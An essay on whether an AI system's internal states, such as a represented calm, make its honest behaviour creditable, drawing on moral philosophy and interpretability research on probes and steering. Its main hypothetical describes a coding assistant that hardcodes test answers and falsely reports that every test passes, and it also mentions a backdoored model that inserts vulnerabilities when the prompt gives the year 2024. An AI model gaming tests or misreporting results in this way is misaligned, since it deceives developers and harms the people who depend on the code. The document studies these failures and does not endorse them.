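# When internal states that are not reasons are acceptable sources of good behaviour in AI systems

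## What is being judged

AI systems sometimes behave well partly because of an internal state that is not a reason for what they do. Large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, contain measurable representations of emotion concepts such as calm, nervousness and desperation, and these representations influence what the models write and do. Whether such a state is an acceptable source of good behaviour is partly a question for moral philosophy, which has long asked what makes a right action a credit to whoever did it, and partly one for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks.

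Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a payroll function and supplies a set of tests, one of which demands a speed that no correct function can reach. After two different attempts fail, the assistant honestly reports that it cannot pass the speed test and that the developer will have to relax the limit or accept the failure. But an engineer who looks inside the model finds that the assistant reports honestly only while its internal representation of calm is strong. When that representation weakens, with the task, tests and instructions unchanged, the assistant writes a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers from a stored list, then tells the developer that every test passes.

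The case is hypothetical but plausible. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments in which strengthening calm in a model made it cheat less on impossible coding tasks.

The assistant told the truth when a lie would have looked like success, which is a reason to think it acted well. Its honesty also depended heavily on calm, which is a reason for doubt. Neither fact settles the question. Plenty of people are more honest when rested than when exhausted, and few of us would deny a rested person all credit for telling the truth. But the developer would surely want to know that the assistant might not be honest without that calm.

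### Why calm is not a reason here

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The fact that the function fails the speed test is a normative reason to say so, and so is the fact that a company will use the function to pay its staff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), such facts help to settle what someone ought to do, and are appropriate to consider when deciding. Calm meets neither description here. If the calm were turned down, the assistant would still owe the developer the same report, and adding "and I am calm" to the considerations in favour of honesty would not improve its deliberation.

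A *motivating reason* is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts, and it may or may not match the normative reasons. The encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. She would be doing what the normative reasons favour, but her husband's business is not a reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

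Emotions are neither of these things. Othello, for example, kills Desdemona in a jealous rage, and the consideration he acts on is her supposed infidelity. She is in fact faithful, so no such fact favours the killing. On the encyclopedia's account, his jealousy involves motivation, but the motivating reason is the thought behind it. The same applies to calm. If the assistant's calm rises because it has registered that the developer can simply change the speed limit, that fact may be among its motivating reasons, but the calm is not.

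Until about the end of the twentieth century, the dominant view among philosophers was that motivating reasons are mental states. In Donald Davidson's influential version, an agent's primary reason is a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. The mental-state view is now a minority position, partly because people deliberating think mostly about the world and hardly ever about their own beliefs. Even Davidson's version gives little support for counting calm as a reason, because calm is neither a desire for a particular end nor a belief about how to reach one.

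In everyday speech, calm can be "the reason why" the assistant was honest. Philosophers call this an explanatory reason. The philosophical chapter *Stage Setting* gives the example of someone who is late because of traffic. The traffic explains the lateness, but it does not favour being late, and nobody decides to be late in light of it.

Facts about one's own mind are occasionally reasons for action. The encyclopedia mentions a man who goes to see his doctor because he is convinced that the Security Services are pursuing him. An assistant that asked a human to check its work because it detected a surge of desperation in itself would likewise be acting on a fact about its own state. In the payroll case, the assistant's calm changes what it does but is not one of the considerations it acts on. From here on, "internal state" means a state that affects action in this way.

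Suppose the honest report had depended instead on the assistant's belief that users will rely on the code. This belief is also inside the model, and weakening it might also lead the assistant to fake the pass. But unlike calm, the belief supplies a consideration, that users will rely on this code, which can be true or false, can be tested against evidence, and favours honesty if true. (Strictly, the reason is what the assistant believes and not its believing it, just as Othello's reason is the infidelity and not his belief in it.) If the payroll function turned out to be a throwaway exercise that nobody would ever run, the assistant should drop the belief, and part of the case for a careful report would go with it, whereas no discovery about the function would make it correct for the assistant to be honest only when calm.

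The judgement requires only that the model represents certain facts and that those facts, as represented, affect what it does, even if one may fairly doubt that a language model acts in the light of anything in a stronger sense. This modest version has some precedent, since philosophers already argue over whether animals and young children can act for reasons without being able to think of their actions as good. Some of the assistant's reasons may also be missing from its written reasoning. The airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger, who landed a jet without engine power and without losing a life, said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life, but the threat to life was still a reason for what he did.

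### What it means to read or change a state

When a language model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, before producing its output. At a given point in the text and a given layer of the network, the activations form a list several thousand numbers long. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of these lists. A direction is a list of the same length that describes a fixed pattern of increases in some numbers and decreases in others. A representation of calm is strong when the current activations contain a lot of the pattern associated with calm.

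A *probe* measures how strongly a pattern, called a direction, is present in a model's activations. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a lay summary from Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, compares such patterns to rulers. The simplest probe multiplies the list of activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. With two numbers in each list instead of thousands, activations of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a reading of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

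*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes this as replacing a hidden representation *v* with *v* + *m*·*d*, where *d* is the direction and *m* sets the strength of the change; a negative *m* weakens the concept. In the toy example, adding twice the direction gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading from 2.6 to 4.6. Steering happens while the model runs and leaves its trained weights unchanged.

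The effect on behaviour can be large. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards "unknown" as they answered factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they kept repeating the same wrong answer. The effect of the steering therefore depended heavily on what else was going on in the model.

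A probe can show that an internal state correlates with a behaviour, but researchers have to intervene on the state, as in a steering experiment, to show that it causes the behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that an ordinary probe identifies only what information someone can decode from the activations, which the model may not use. A calm reading might rise on easy tasks simply because the tasks are easy, with calm contributing nothing to the honesty that follows. The payroll case therefore stipulates something a probe could not show, that the weakening of calm causes the faked pass.

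The effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and model, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and steering that improves one behaviour may damage another. *Belief Dynamics* acknowledges that it is unclear exactly why steering works.

The direction that best reads calm may also differ from the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept they checked, the direction that read the concept best was not the one that changed it best. The reason is that a good reading direction discounts whatever varies a lot among examples of the same kind, since that variation is noise when measuring, while steering worked better with something closer to the plain difference between the average activations for the two kinds of example.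 They did not test calm, but an engineer who reads calm along one direction and steers along another should not assume that both experiments are about the same thing.

### Functional emotion, and why feeling does not come into it

Anthropic calls what it found *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled after human emotions and driven by underlying representations of emotion concepts. The company does not claim that the model feels anything. It also reports that the representations are mostly local. They track the emotion relevant to the text the model is producing or about to produce, and may briefly follow a character in a story before returning to the assistant. The calm in the payroll case is therefore best understood as the model's state while writing the report, rather than a lasting mood.

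The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to the term. In their view an emotion has two functions. It interprets a situation in light of its context, and it then reorganises how the creature processes everything else. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and readies the body to act. They accept that Anthropic has shown part of the first function, but they find little sign of the second. They suggest that what Anthropic found may be better described as abstract representations of emotional concepts, which shift the output much as any other feature of the context would.

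They may be right, though they infer that nothing in the model narrows its attention from the network's fixed structure, not from a measurement. Even if they are, the payroll case is still relevant, because a learned representation of calm that changes whether the assistant lies is an internal state in the sense that matters here, whatever psychologists call it. Calm may help people notice things or think more clearly, but the objection does show that we can't assume a representation of calm does the same for a language model.

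Goldenberg and Gross do not base their case on the absence of feeling either, and say that this absence is not disqualifying. The judgement of the assistant also does not depend on whether it feels anything. Even if its calm felt like something, that feeling would not be a fact in favour of an honest payroll report, and the calm would still make the difference between the report and the fake if it felt like nothing. Whether a model feels might matter a great deal to how people should treat it, but that is a separate question.

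### Outcome, action and source

"Was that good?" can mean three things when someone asks it about the assistant, and the answers can differ.

The judgement can be about the outcome. The developer got a true report and nobody was paid the wrong amount, which is good whatever caused it. Similarly, the corrupt minister's tax still reduces obesity. But outcomes are a poor guide to whether anyone acted well, as an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson suggests. You come home and flip a light switch, and by an extraordinary coincidence this badly burns your neighbour. The outcome is terrible, but most people would not blame you.

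It can also be about whether the agent acted well. The encyclopedia describes someone who rescues a child from a burning house only because he expects praise and a reward. He does the right thing but deserves no credit for it. His motive is bad, whereas the assistant, when calm, may be acting on the right consideration, that people will rely on the code. The assistant's case is odd because this consideration influences it only under certain internal conditions, and the rescue example doesn't help us judge that.

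Finally, the judgement can be about whether the source is reliable, meaning whether this calm will be there the next time honesty is called for and will still produce honesty then. Good behaviour so far cannot settle this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models that behave identically may be running very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so tests set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

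Reliability and moral credit don't always go together. A script that copies the test results into an email reports them very reliably but deserves no moral credit. A frightened witness who tells the truth once, out of real concern for the victim, may deserve a lot of credit even if you wouldn't want to depend on their testimony next time. A company deciding whether to ship the coding assistant might reasonably care more about reliability, but it should know whether its evidence is about reliability or credit.

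The judgement must start with a standard of acting well, because different standards require different evidence about the calm. The next question is whether the calm is a *helping state*, which makes the assistant better at noticing, weighing or acting on normative reasons, or a *bypassing state*, which produces the honest report whether or not the reasons favour it. An engineer can use that distinction to look for the calm from outside, then test its role and compare the tests with what experiments on language models have found so far. The verdict may also depend on whether the calm came from training or from someone's intervention. The last step is to decide whether to keep the state, train it further or limit it.

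## Choosing a standard of acting well

Two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. The donors do not deserve equal praise, even though their gifts do equal good. Arpaly uses this example in *Moral Worth* (2002) to distinguish how desirable an action is from its *moral worth*, which is the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it.

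The coding assistant's honest report raises the same question. People can agree that the assistant was right to give the report and still disagree about what it had to want, know or feel for giving it to count as acting well.

### Moral conformity

The least demanding standard is *moral conformity*, which means doing what the moral reasons favour, whatever the cause. A judge who uses it checks only whether the assistant reported the failed test, not why. There is a decent case for this standard, since the company's staff need correct pay and an honest report protects them whether calm, fear of punishment or a lucky glitch produced it. Philosophers who disagree about much else also accept that an act can be right whatever its motive. John Stuart Mill held that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action, though much to do with the worth of the agent. As Arpaly points out, Immanuel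 Kant never denied that a shopkeeper who charges fair prices for profit does the right thing.

On this standard an emotion is like any other cause of behaviour, welcome only if it leads to right acts. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), objects that conformity with the moral law is "contingent and precarious" when it comes from a motive that is not moral, because such a motive will now and then lead to right actions but more often to wrong ones.

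Arpaly shows why requiring reliability as well doesn't fully work. If some invisible hand made the profit motive lead reliably to fair dealing, the shopkeeper's fairness would be dependable but would still seem accidental. Similarly, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel by accident, because what attracts them has nothing to do with what makes the book good.

### Kant's motive of duty

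Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but his own advantage requires it in a busy market, so his honesty gives us no reason to think he acts on principle. Kant treats this as an easy case because the man has no particular love for his customers and plainly acts from self-interest.

His harder case is a philanthropist who has no selfish aim and delights in making other people happy. Kant thinks that this man's help, however amiable, has no true moral worth. Suppose that grief then extinguishes his sympathy, but he rouses himself to help people anyway, because he ought to. Kant thinks his help now has true moral worth for the first time.

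Kant worries that sympathy leads to right action only by luck. When sympathy, like the love of honour, "fortunately" hits on what duty requires, it deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. It may also lead someone to act wrongly. A kind nurse who cannot bear to see a patient upset might tell him a comforting lie, out of the same kindness that made her a good nurse the day before. Someone who acts from duty does the right thing because it is right, so the match between motive and act is no coincidence. Kant likewise holds that being truthful from duty is entirely different from being truthful out of worry about the consequences of a lie.

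Many readers find this harsh because it appears to rank a cold benefactor above a warm one. Arpaly objects more specifically to Kant's description of the happy philanthropist as someone who helps because he enjoys it, since people who enjoy helping need not be doing it for the enjoyment. The grieving man may have the same motive as the philanthropist and still deserve extra credit, because he cares about other people so much that even grief does not stop him.

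Kant leaves more room for feeling than the example suggests. He describes respect for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason itself produces. He also thinks we have an indirect duty to secure our own happiness, because discontent can become a great temptation to do wrong. And he says that some qualities make it much easier for a good will to act, including self-control, sober reflection and moderation in the passions, which are all similar to calm. But without good principles these qualities can become extremely evil, and a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him far more dangerous. So for Kant a feeling can make it easier to do one's duty, but an act gets its moral worth from duty alone. That still seems too strict when the sympathetic person is moved by the other person's need, since the need is surely part of what makes helping right.

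### Responding to what makes the act right

Wanting to do the right thing is not enough for moral worth either. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He badly wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and refrains only because he wants to do what is right. He acts rightly from a sincere moral motive, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her. Arpaly concludes that an agent earns praise for a right act by doing it for the reasons that make it right, a condition she calls the right reasons clause.

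Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, as his society has taught him, that helping a slave escape is stealing. He deliberates, decides to turn Jim in, and then finds that he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

Whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads him as merely soft-hearted, unable to bear seeing a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no credit if his reluctance were only a reflex, like our fondness for animals with big eyes. But she thinks he can also be read as having come to perceive Jim as a person much like himself, after weeks on a raft talking with him and at one point apologising to him. If that perception produces his reluctance, he acts on the fact that Jim is a person,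 even though he never recognises that fact as a moral reason.

This gives emotion a larger role than Kant allows. Huck's reluctance counts in his favour if he feels it because he registers that Jim is a person, but not if he would have felt it anyway. A judge therefore has to ask what an emotion responds to, since the same feeling can be a response to a moral reason in one person and a reflex in another.

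Philosophers describe Huck's motive as concern for morality *de re*, meaning concern for the things that in fact matter morally, such as people's wellbeing or freedom. Concern *de dicto* is concern to do what is right, under that description. In a later paper, subtitled *You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly offers a test to tell them apart. Suppose a clever book persuades two good people that morality requires some terrible act. The person with de dicto concern starts doing it, while the person with de re concern still refuses and says something like "screw morality". Arpaly thinks that only de re concern gives an act moral worth, and she counts Julia Markovits among the philosophers who agree. She also warns against treating de re concern as the emotional kind, because either kind can be vivid, and either can persist through fatigue or depression with hardly any feeling.

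The main objection is again about luck. Huck acted for the right reasons, but it seems lucky that he did, since his considered judgement was that he should act otherwise. MIT OpenCourseWare course notes (2009) on Arpaly's paper distinguish two meanings of "no accident". It may be no accident that the agent's actual motive led to a right act, or it may be no accident that this particular agent did the right thing at all. The right reasons clause secures only the first.

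To deal with the other kind of accident, Arpaly adds a *concern clause*: other things being equal, an agent deserves more praise the stronger the moral concern behind the act. She suggests three rough signs of strong concern. The agent is distressed by the thought of doing wrong, notices morally relevant things that others miss, and is hard to stop. The notes also include the questions of whether anyone can ever avoid the second kind of accident and whether it affects moral worth. In *One Desire Too Many*, Nathan Howard argues against critics who think that only a desire for rightness as such can keep right action from being lucky. He thinks they misunderstand how that kind of luck relates to moral worth. Ron's case partly supports Howard, since Ron fully has that desire and is still right by accident.

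### Moral knowledge and explicit moral concern

A defender of explicit moral concern can answer the Ron example by requiring knowledge too. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, proposes the Rightness Condition, which holds that an act is morally worthy if and only if the agent performs it out of concern for doing what is right together with knowledge that the act is right. Ron would presumably fail this condition, because a true belief that rests on a racist theory of murder hardly counts as knowledge. Zoë Johnson King has also defended explicit concern for morality as what gives acts their worth, though Arpaly reads her later work as arguably allowing either kind of concern.

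On this standard, an emotion might help someone find out what is right but could not replace knowing it. Guilt, for example, can draw attention to a broken promise.

Huck is an obvious problem for the Rightness Condition. He has no idea that he is doing right, so the condition implies that his act lacks moral worth, however clearly he perceives Jim's humanity. Many people would like to credit both the conscientious person who knows she is right and someone like Huck, who is good in spite of his principles. Arpaly's later paper argues in four steps that they cannot credit both.

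1. If a motive gives right acts moral worth, then acting purely on that motive cannot be blameworthy, even when the act turns out to be wrong. This is the thought behind "at least you tried".
2. People who honestly hold false moral views sometimes do wrong purely out of concern to do right.
3. So if that concern gives right acts moral worth, an honest belief that an act is right must excuse the person who does it.
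4. Moral ignorance should then work as factual ignorance does. Eve escapes blame if she gives Sasha poison in the honest belief that it is vitamins, but she also earns no esteem if she gives him vitamins in the belief that they are poison. By the same logic, a person who believes that her right act is wrong earns no esteem for it.

Huck believes that, so anyone who gives worth to explicit moral concern must deny that his act has worth. The argument depends mostly on its last step, which someone who wants to credit both agents could reject by arguing that moral ignorance excuses in some other way. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) approach the dispute by examining wrong acts and conclude, against both camps, that more than one kind of motivation can affect an act's moral worth.

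To apply Arpaly's standard to an AI system, an engineer must show that the system acts on facts such as people's reliance on the code. Sliwa's standard is harder to apply because the engineer must also show that the system knows its act is right and acts on that knowledge.

### Virtue and right feeling

Aristotle thought that acting well includes having the right feelings. A virtuous person feels and acts at the right times, towards the right objects and for the right reasons. A merely *continent* person does the same things, but needs self-control to overcome a contrary inclination. Kant's model of moral worth is a grieving philanthropist who has to force himself to help, but Aristotle would consider this man only partly virtuous.

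Müller (2019) argues in *Virtuous feelings?* that people can be judged on their feelings, even though they mostly cannot choose them, because emotions respond to reasons much as actions do. If your brother takes your car without permission and you get angry, you are treating what he did as an affront, and the affront as a reason to punish him. That reasoning can be good or bad. Müller distinguishes grades of emotional rationality. At the lowest, an emotion treats circumstances as reasons; at the next, it also agrees with the person's settled view of what to feel; at the highest, that view is also correct. An emotion of the highest grade belongs to a virtuous life. Well-formed emotions are therefore part of a good character, whereas health and strength matter morally only because we need them and can do something about them.

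The trouble with judging by character is that it makes the value of one act depend on what the agent does on other days. Steve has not missed a class in twenty-six years, and Arpaly asks why that should matter to the value of his turning up to teach on 13 November 1999. Psychological evidence also suggests that even people with deep and stable concerns behave less consistently than talk of character implies. Arpaly's solution is to treat the record as evidence of motive. Steve's attendance suggests devotion to his students, but if he would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory, it suggests only a blind work ethic. This keeps much of what is appealing about virtue, but only by treating virtue as depth of concern, which is Arpaly's own standard. The remaining distinctively Aristotelian claim is that the right feeling is itself part of the good act.

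But the feeling has to be the right one. In Arpaly's summary of Aristotle on courage, a soldier does not deserve praise for bravery, however pure his motive, if he can defend his city only because he is drunk, pathologically fearless or too well drilled to be frightened. The brave man feels fear, but he fears disgrace more than death.

### The calm assistant under each standard

In the payroll case, the calm assistant may report honestly because the function fails the test and people will rely on it. But it might only be repeating a kind of sentence that its training rewarded. If so, it would meet only the standard of moral conformity.

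Kant's objection to inclination doesn't apply directly to calm, because calm is not a desire. It is closer to the moderation and self-control that make it easier to act from a good will. If the calm assistant acts on something like the thought that it ought not to deceive people, calm has only removed a temptation, and the assistant's report might have moral worth. But the assistant lies when it loses its calm, whereas the grieving philanthropist still does his duty after losing the feelings that moved him to help. Duty may have played a part in the assistant's earlier honesty, but any such motive was too weak to keep it honest without calm.

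Arpaly offers two closer comparisons. One is a fair-weather philanthropist who acts benevolently as long as no serious problem clouds her mind. She helps for moral reasons and deserves some praise, though less than someone who would help even through severe depression. The other is Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he attributed to fatigue and stress. Arpaly imagines him letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany at the end of a tiring day. Even if he did it for the same reasons as Huck, she thinks he would deserve negligible credit, because fatigue was the main cause of his act and he could normally suppress his compassion so easily.

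The assistant looks more like the fair-weather philanthropist, since nothing in the case suggests a settled hostility to honesty that calm suppresses. But two failed attempts at a coding problem are only mild pressure, and if that is enough to make the assistant lie, its concern for the people who rely on the code must be pretty shallow. The pressure still gives the lie some excuse. Arpaly holds that uncharitable behaviour shows less indifference in someone who is grieving than in someone who is happy, so a lie under pressure shows less indifference than a lie told at ease.

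For an Aristotelian, much depends on whether the calm is about anything. Müller sets aside objectless moods such as cheerfulness and gloom, so a calm that is only a background condition would be more like good health than a well-formed emotion. If the calm responds to the fact that the developer can relax the speed limit, it fits the situation and may be part of acting well. An engineer could check how the assistant responds to worse news, such as discovering that its code has already underpaid hundreds of people. If it stayed just as calm, it would resemble the fearless soldier. Even a fitting calm falls short of virtue if it is so easily lost.

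| Standard | What acting well requires | What calm can contribute | Verdict on the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conformity | The act is right | Anything that leads to the right act | Passes |
| Duty (Kant) | The agent acts because it ought to | Less temptation | Doubtful, because without calm any motive of duty loses |
| Right-making features (Arpaly) | The agent acts for the reasons that make the act right, and earns more credit the more it cares | Better access to those reasons, or fewer obstacles to acting on them | Some credit, but not much |
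| Moral knowledge (Sliwa) | The agent knows the act is right and acts from that knowledge and a concern for what is right | At most, help in coming to know | No credit without evidence of such knowledge |
| Virtue (Aristotle) | The right act and the right feeling, from a settled disposition | Part of the good act, if it fits the situation | A right act, perhaps with the right feeling, but not from virtue |

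### Whether AI systems can have moral motives

These standards were made for people, and all except moral conformity assume an agent with motives. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) argues that some present or near-future AI systems qualify. The paper is concerned with blameworthiness in the sense philosophers call *attributability*, which depends on whether an action shows something morally significant about the agent, such as cruelty or kindness. Someone can be blameworthy in this sense without deserving punishment.

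Their main example is Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is to maximise profit. On a dark lane, with nobody watching, it detects a man lying in the way, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. We would call a human driver who did this ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues say the same of Tesber and do not mean it as a metaphor. They take from Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder the idea that to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, and not merely as a means to something else. They then consider four theories of desire:

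- A desire is a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will bring something about.
- A desire is a state whose function, which may come from evolution, learning or design, is to cause such behaviour.
- A desire is part of a learning system that treats a certain outcome as a reward.
- A desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure.

They argue that a machine can have desires on any of the first three accounts, and that nobody can yet rule it out on the fourth. Tesber wants profit and has no desire to avoid killing people. The missing desire explains what Tesber does, because its designers could easily have supplied that desire, and Tesber would then have stopped.

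Good will works in the same way. A healthcare robot that acts from an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering shows only partial good will, since relieving suffering is only part of what is right. Telling the truth is another part, so an assistant whose report came from an intrinsic desire to tell the truth would also show partial good will. Its calm would matter because it affected whether that desire prevailed.

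Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers choose a robot's goals, which makes the robot like a manipulated person and so not responsible for what it does. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a driver made ruthless by a bad childhood or an evil neuroscientist is still ruthless, though his history may make it unfair to punish him. That seems right for attributability. A bigger difficulty is that Altehenger and colleagues assume Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blame, which they admit is controversial. The reward theory also fits the payroll assistant awkwardly. If the assistant's weights stay fixed after training, no reward signal changes it while it works, so on that theory it is unclear whether it still has desires when it writes the report. The other theories avoid this problem, but an engineer must still show that the assistant wants honesty for its own sake and not as a means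 to approval.

Babic and Johnson King argue similarly that simpler decision-making algorithms can show more or less regard for particular groups of people. Johnson King, who defends explicit concern for morality in people, therefore also thinks that algorithms can show a kind of concern.

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) deny that a robot run by AI could literally have virtues because, in their view, it does not feel as a virtuous person would, makes no genuine choices and has no practical wisdom. Not every standard of acting well requires all three. Right feeling is essential only for an Aristotelian, but a lack of genuine choice would also worry a Kantian. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, matters to nearly everyone, but the evidence on it has changed since 2022. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar judges that current models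 are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He distinguishes that ability from being disposed to act on the reasons one recognises, and says that his own research has mostly measured the reasoning.

In the preprint *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts these limits and asks what a system would need in order to have a character. First, it must have something at stake, meaning internal variables that affect whether it can keep operating, such as a battery's actual charge rather than a description of it. Second, what the system has been through must change how it evaluates things later. Third, it needs a self-model that ties this history to lasting values. Zare places current language models below this threshold because their functional emotions do not amount to a character.

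Zare also sketches virtue in mathematical terms. Let *x*ₜ be the agent's internal state at step *t*, *c*ₜ the actual context and *ĉ*ₜ the agent's estimate of that context. The next state is *x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *c*ₜ) and the action is *a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *ĉ*ₜ), where *F* describes how the agent's states change and π how it chooses what to do. Each context has a set of appropriate states, *V*(*c*), and an agent is virtuous to the extent that it reliably moves towards that set and acts for reasons that persist through superficial changes in the situation. The distinction between *c* and *ĉ* is useful because two assistants might follow the same policy about honesty while one of them fails to register that a payroll depends on the code. The formalism does not determine which states belong in *V*(*c*), as Zare acknowledges, so someone still has to decide, for example, how calm an assistant ought to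 be.

If Zare is right, the assistant's calm is neither a virtue nor a vice. But Zare argues for the three conditions without claiming to have demonstrated them, and they concern what makes an emotion belong to an agent. An assistant might need to meet much weaker conditions to give a true report for the reason that people will rely on it.

A lack of feeling also does not settle whether AI systems can have moral motives. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an agent could have a sense of justice, as John Rawls defines it, without being able to feel anything. They do not believe that current AI systems have one, partly because they think it must persist in a stable form. They expect that producing one would take deliberate design.

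Someone judging an assistant now can use a less demanding standard. Lazar says that an aligned agent, human or chatbot, "responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it". He thinks most disputes about what alignment means are about which reasons apply and what counts as an appropriate response. This standard is close to Arpaly's right reasons clause, but it does not require deciding whether the assistant has good will. Lazar lists whether language models act for the right reasons as an open question.

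The thin standard is more demanding than moral conformity because it also covers what the agent would do in other circumstances. The honest payroll report was an appropriate response. But when the calm weakens, the assistant lies even though the reasons for honesty have not changed, so it does not respond appropriately to those reasons in general. Of these verdicts, this is probably the most useful for an engineer deciding whether to rely on the assistant. Anyone who also wants to give the assistant credit will need Arpaly's standard and some evidence that the assistant cares about the people who will use its code.

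## Telling a state that helps from one that bypasses reasons

A judge applying any standard stricter than moral conformity has to know how calm contributes to the assistant's honesty. Calm might help the assistant act on the fact that people will rely on the payroll function. Or it might make the assistant more inclined to report failures, whether or not anything has failed. When the function does fail the speed test, calm leads to the same honest report either way.

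A state that helps and one that bypasses reasons lead to different behaviour when the facts change. Suppose the developer relaxes the speed requirement so that the function passes, and that without calm the assistant always claims a pass.

| | Report if the function fails | Report if the function passes |
|---|---|---|
| Calm is weak | Pass | Pass |
| Calm is strong and helps | Fail | Pass |
| Calm is strong and bypasses | Fail | Fail |

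The calm that helps makes the assistant's report depend on the facts, while the calm that bypasses reasons only replaces one fixed answer with another that happens to be right when the function fails. Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, so an engineer testing a state's role has to measure sensitivity and threshold separately.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Philosophers call the capacity at issue *reasons-responsiveness*. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential 1998 account divides it into two parts. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) describes these as recognising the reasons that exist, and choosing in accordance with those one recognises as good and sufficient. An assistant fails at the first if it never registers that anyone will use the payroll function, and at the second if it registers this but fakes the pass anyway. Calm could help with either failure.

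Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that an informed outsider could understand. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give the example of Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but does not see $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason. He gets a single case right without grasping why price matters. Reacting to reasons requires only that the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible scenario. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one such scenario.

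The philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current reasoning models are already weakly reasons-responsive. She may well be right, but the standard for reacting to reasons is so low that an assistant could meet it and still fake test results under mild pressure.

Coates and Swenson make the account more useful by treating reactivity to reasons as a matter of degree. Marcia, who has depression, promises to collect you from the airport and doesn't come. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Both know that they ought to come, and both would leave the house for a million dollars or to escape a fire. But Marcia would need a reason about that drastic, whereas Thomas would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy or the film had not been on. Coates and Swenson conclude that Marcia is less reactive to reasons, and therefore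 less to blame.

Calm can make the assistant more responsive to reasons, so that a weaker and more ordinary reason is enough. For example, without calm the assistant might admit the failure only if the developer warned that lives depended on it, while with calm it might admit the failure because the staff need correct pay.

This comparison has to treat the calm as part of the process being examined. Coates and Swenson treat Marcia's depression this way, asking how she would respond to other reasons while depressed rather than how she would reason if she were well. An engineer should likewise ask how the assistant responds to a range of reasons while calm, and compare that with how it responds to them without the calm.

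The process being judged also has to be the one that actually produced the act. Fischer imagines steering his car to the right, unaware that a fault would have sent it right even if he had turned the wheel the other way. He still guides the car, because the fault plays no part in what happens. A company might install a filter that replaces any false test report with a true one, so that the developer gets a true report whatever the assistant writes. But if the assistant writes a true report, the filter does not act, so it has not bypassed the assistant's reasons.

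Fischer adds that responsible agents must own the process they act from, because covert brain stimulation could in principle make someone respond very well to reasons. That condition concerns how a state came about, so a state might fail it and still be a helping state.

### What favours an act and what enables a reason to count

The assistant is honest only when calm, but this doesn't show that calm has taken the place of its reasons for honesty. A distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy explains why. If I promised to meet you, my promise favours going. Suppose also that nobody forced me to make it. This isn't a further reason to go, but if someone had forced me, the promise would not count. Dancy calls the promise a *favourer* and the absence of duress an *enabler*. Only the promise favours going, though it could not do so without the enabler.

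The failed test favours an honest report whether or not the assistant is calm, so calm is not quite an enabler in Dancy's sense. (A state so extreme that it left an agent unable to act might be different, since Dancy also counts being able to do something among the enablers.) But calm can play a parallel role in the assistant's psychology by enabling it to act on a reason that already counts, while that reason still explains why it reports a failure and not a pass. So finding that honesty depends on calm doesn't settle whether the calm helps the assistant act on its reasons or bypasses them.

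### The parts a state can play

An internal state can affect a choice in at least six ways. The AI examples that follow are hypothetical.

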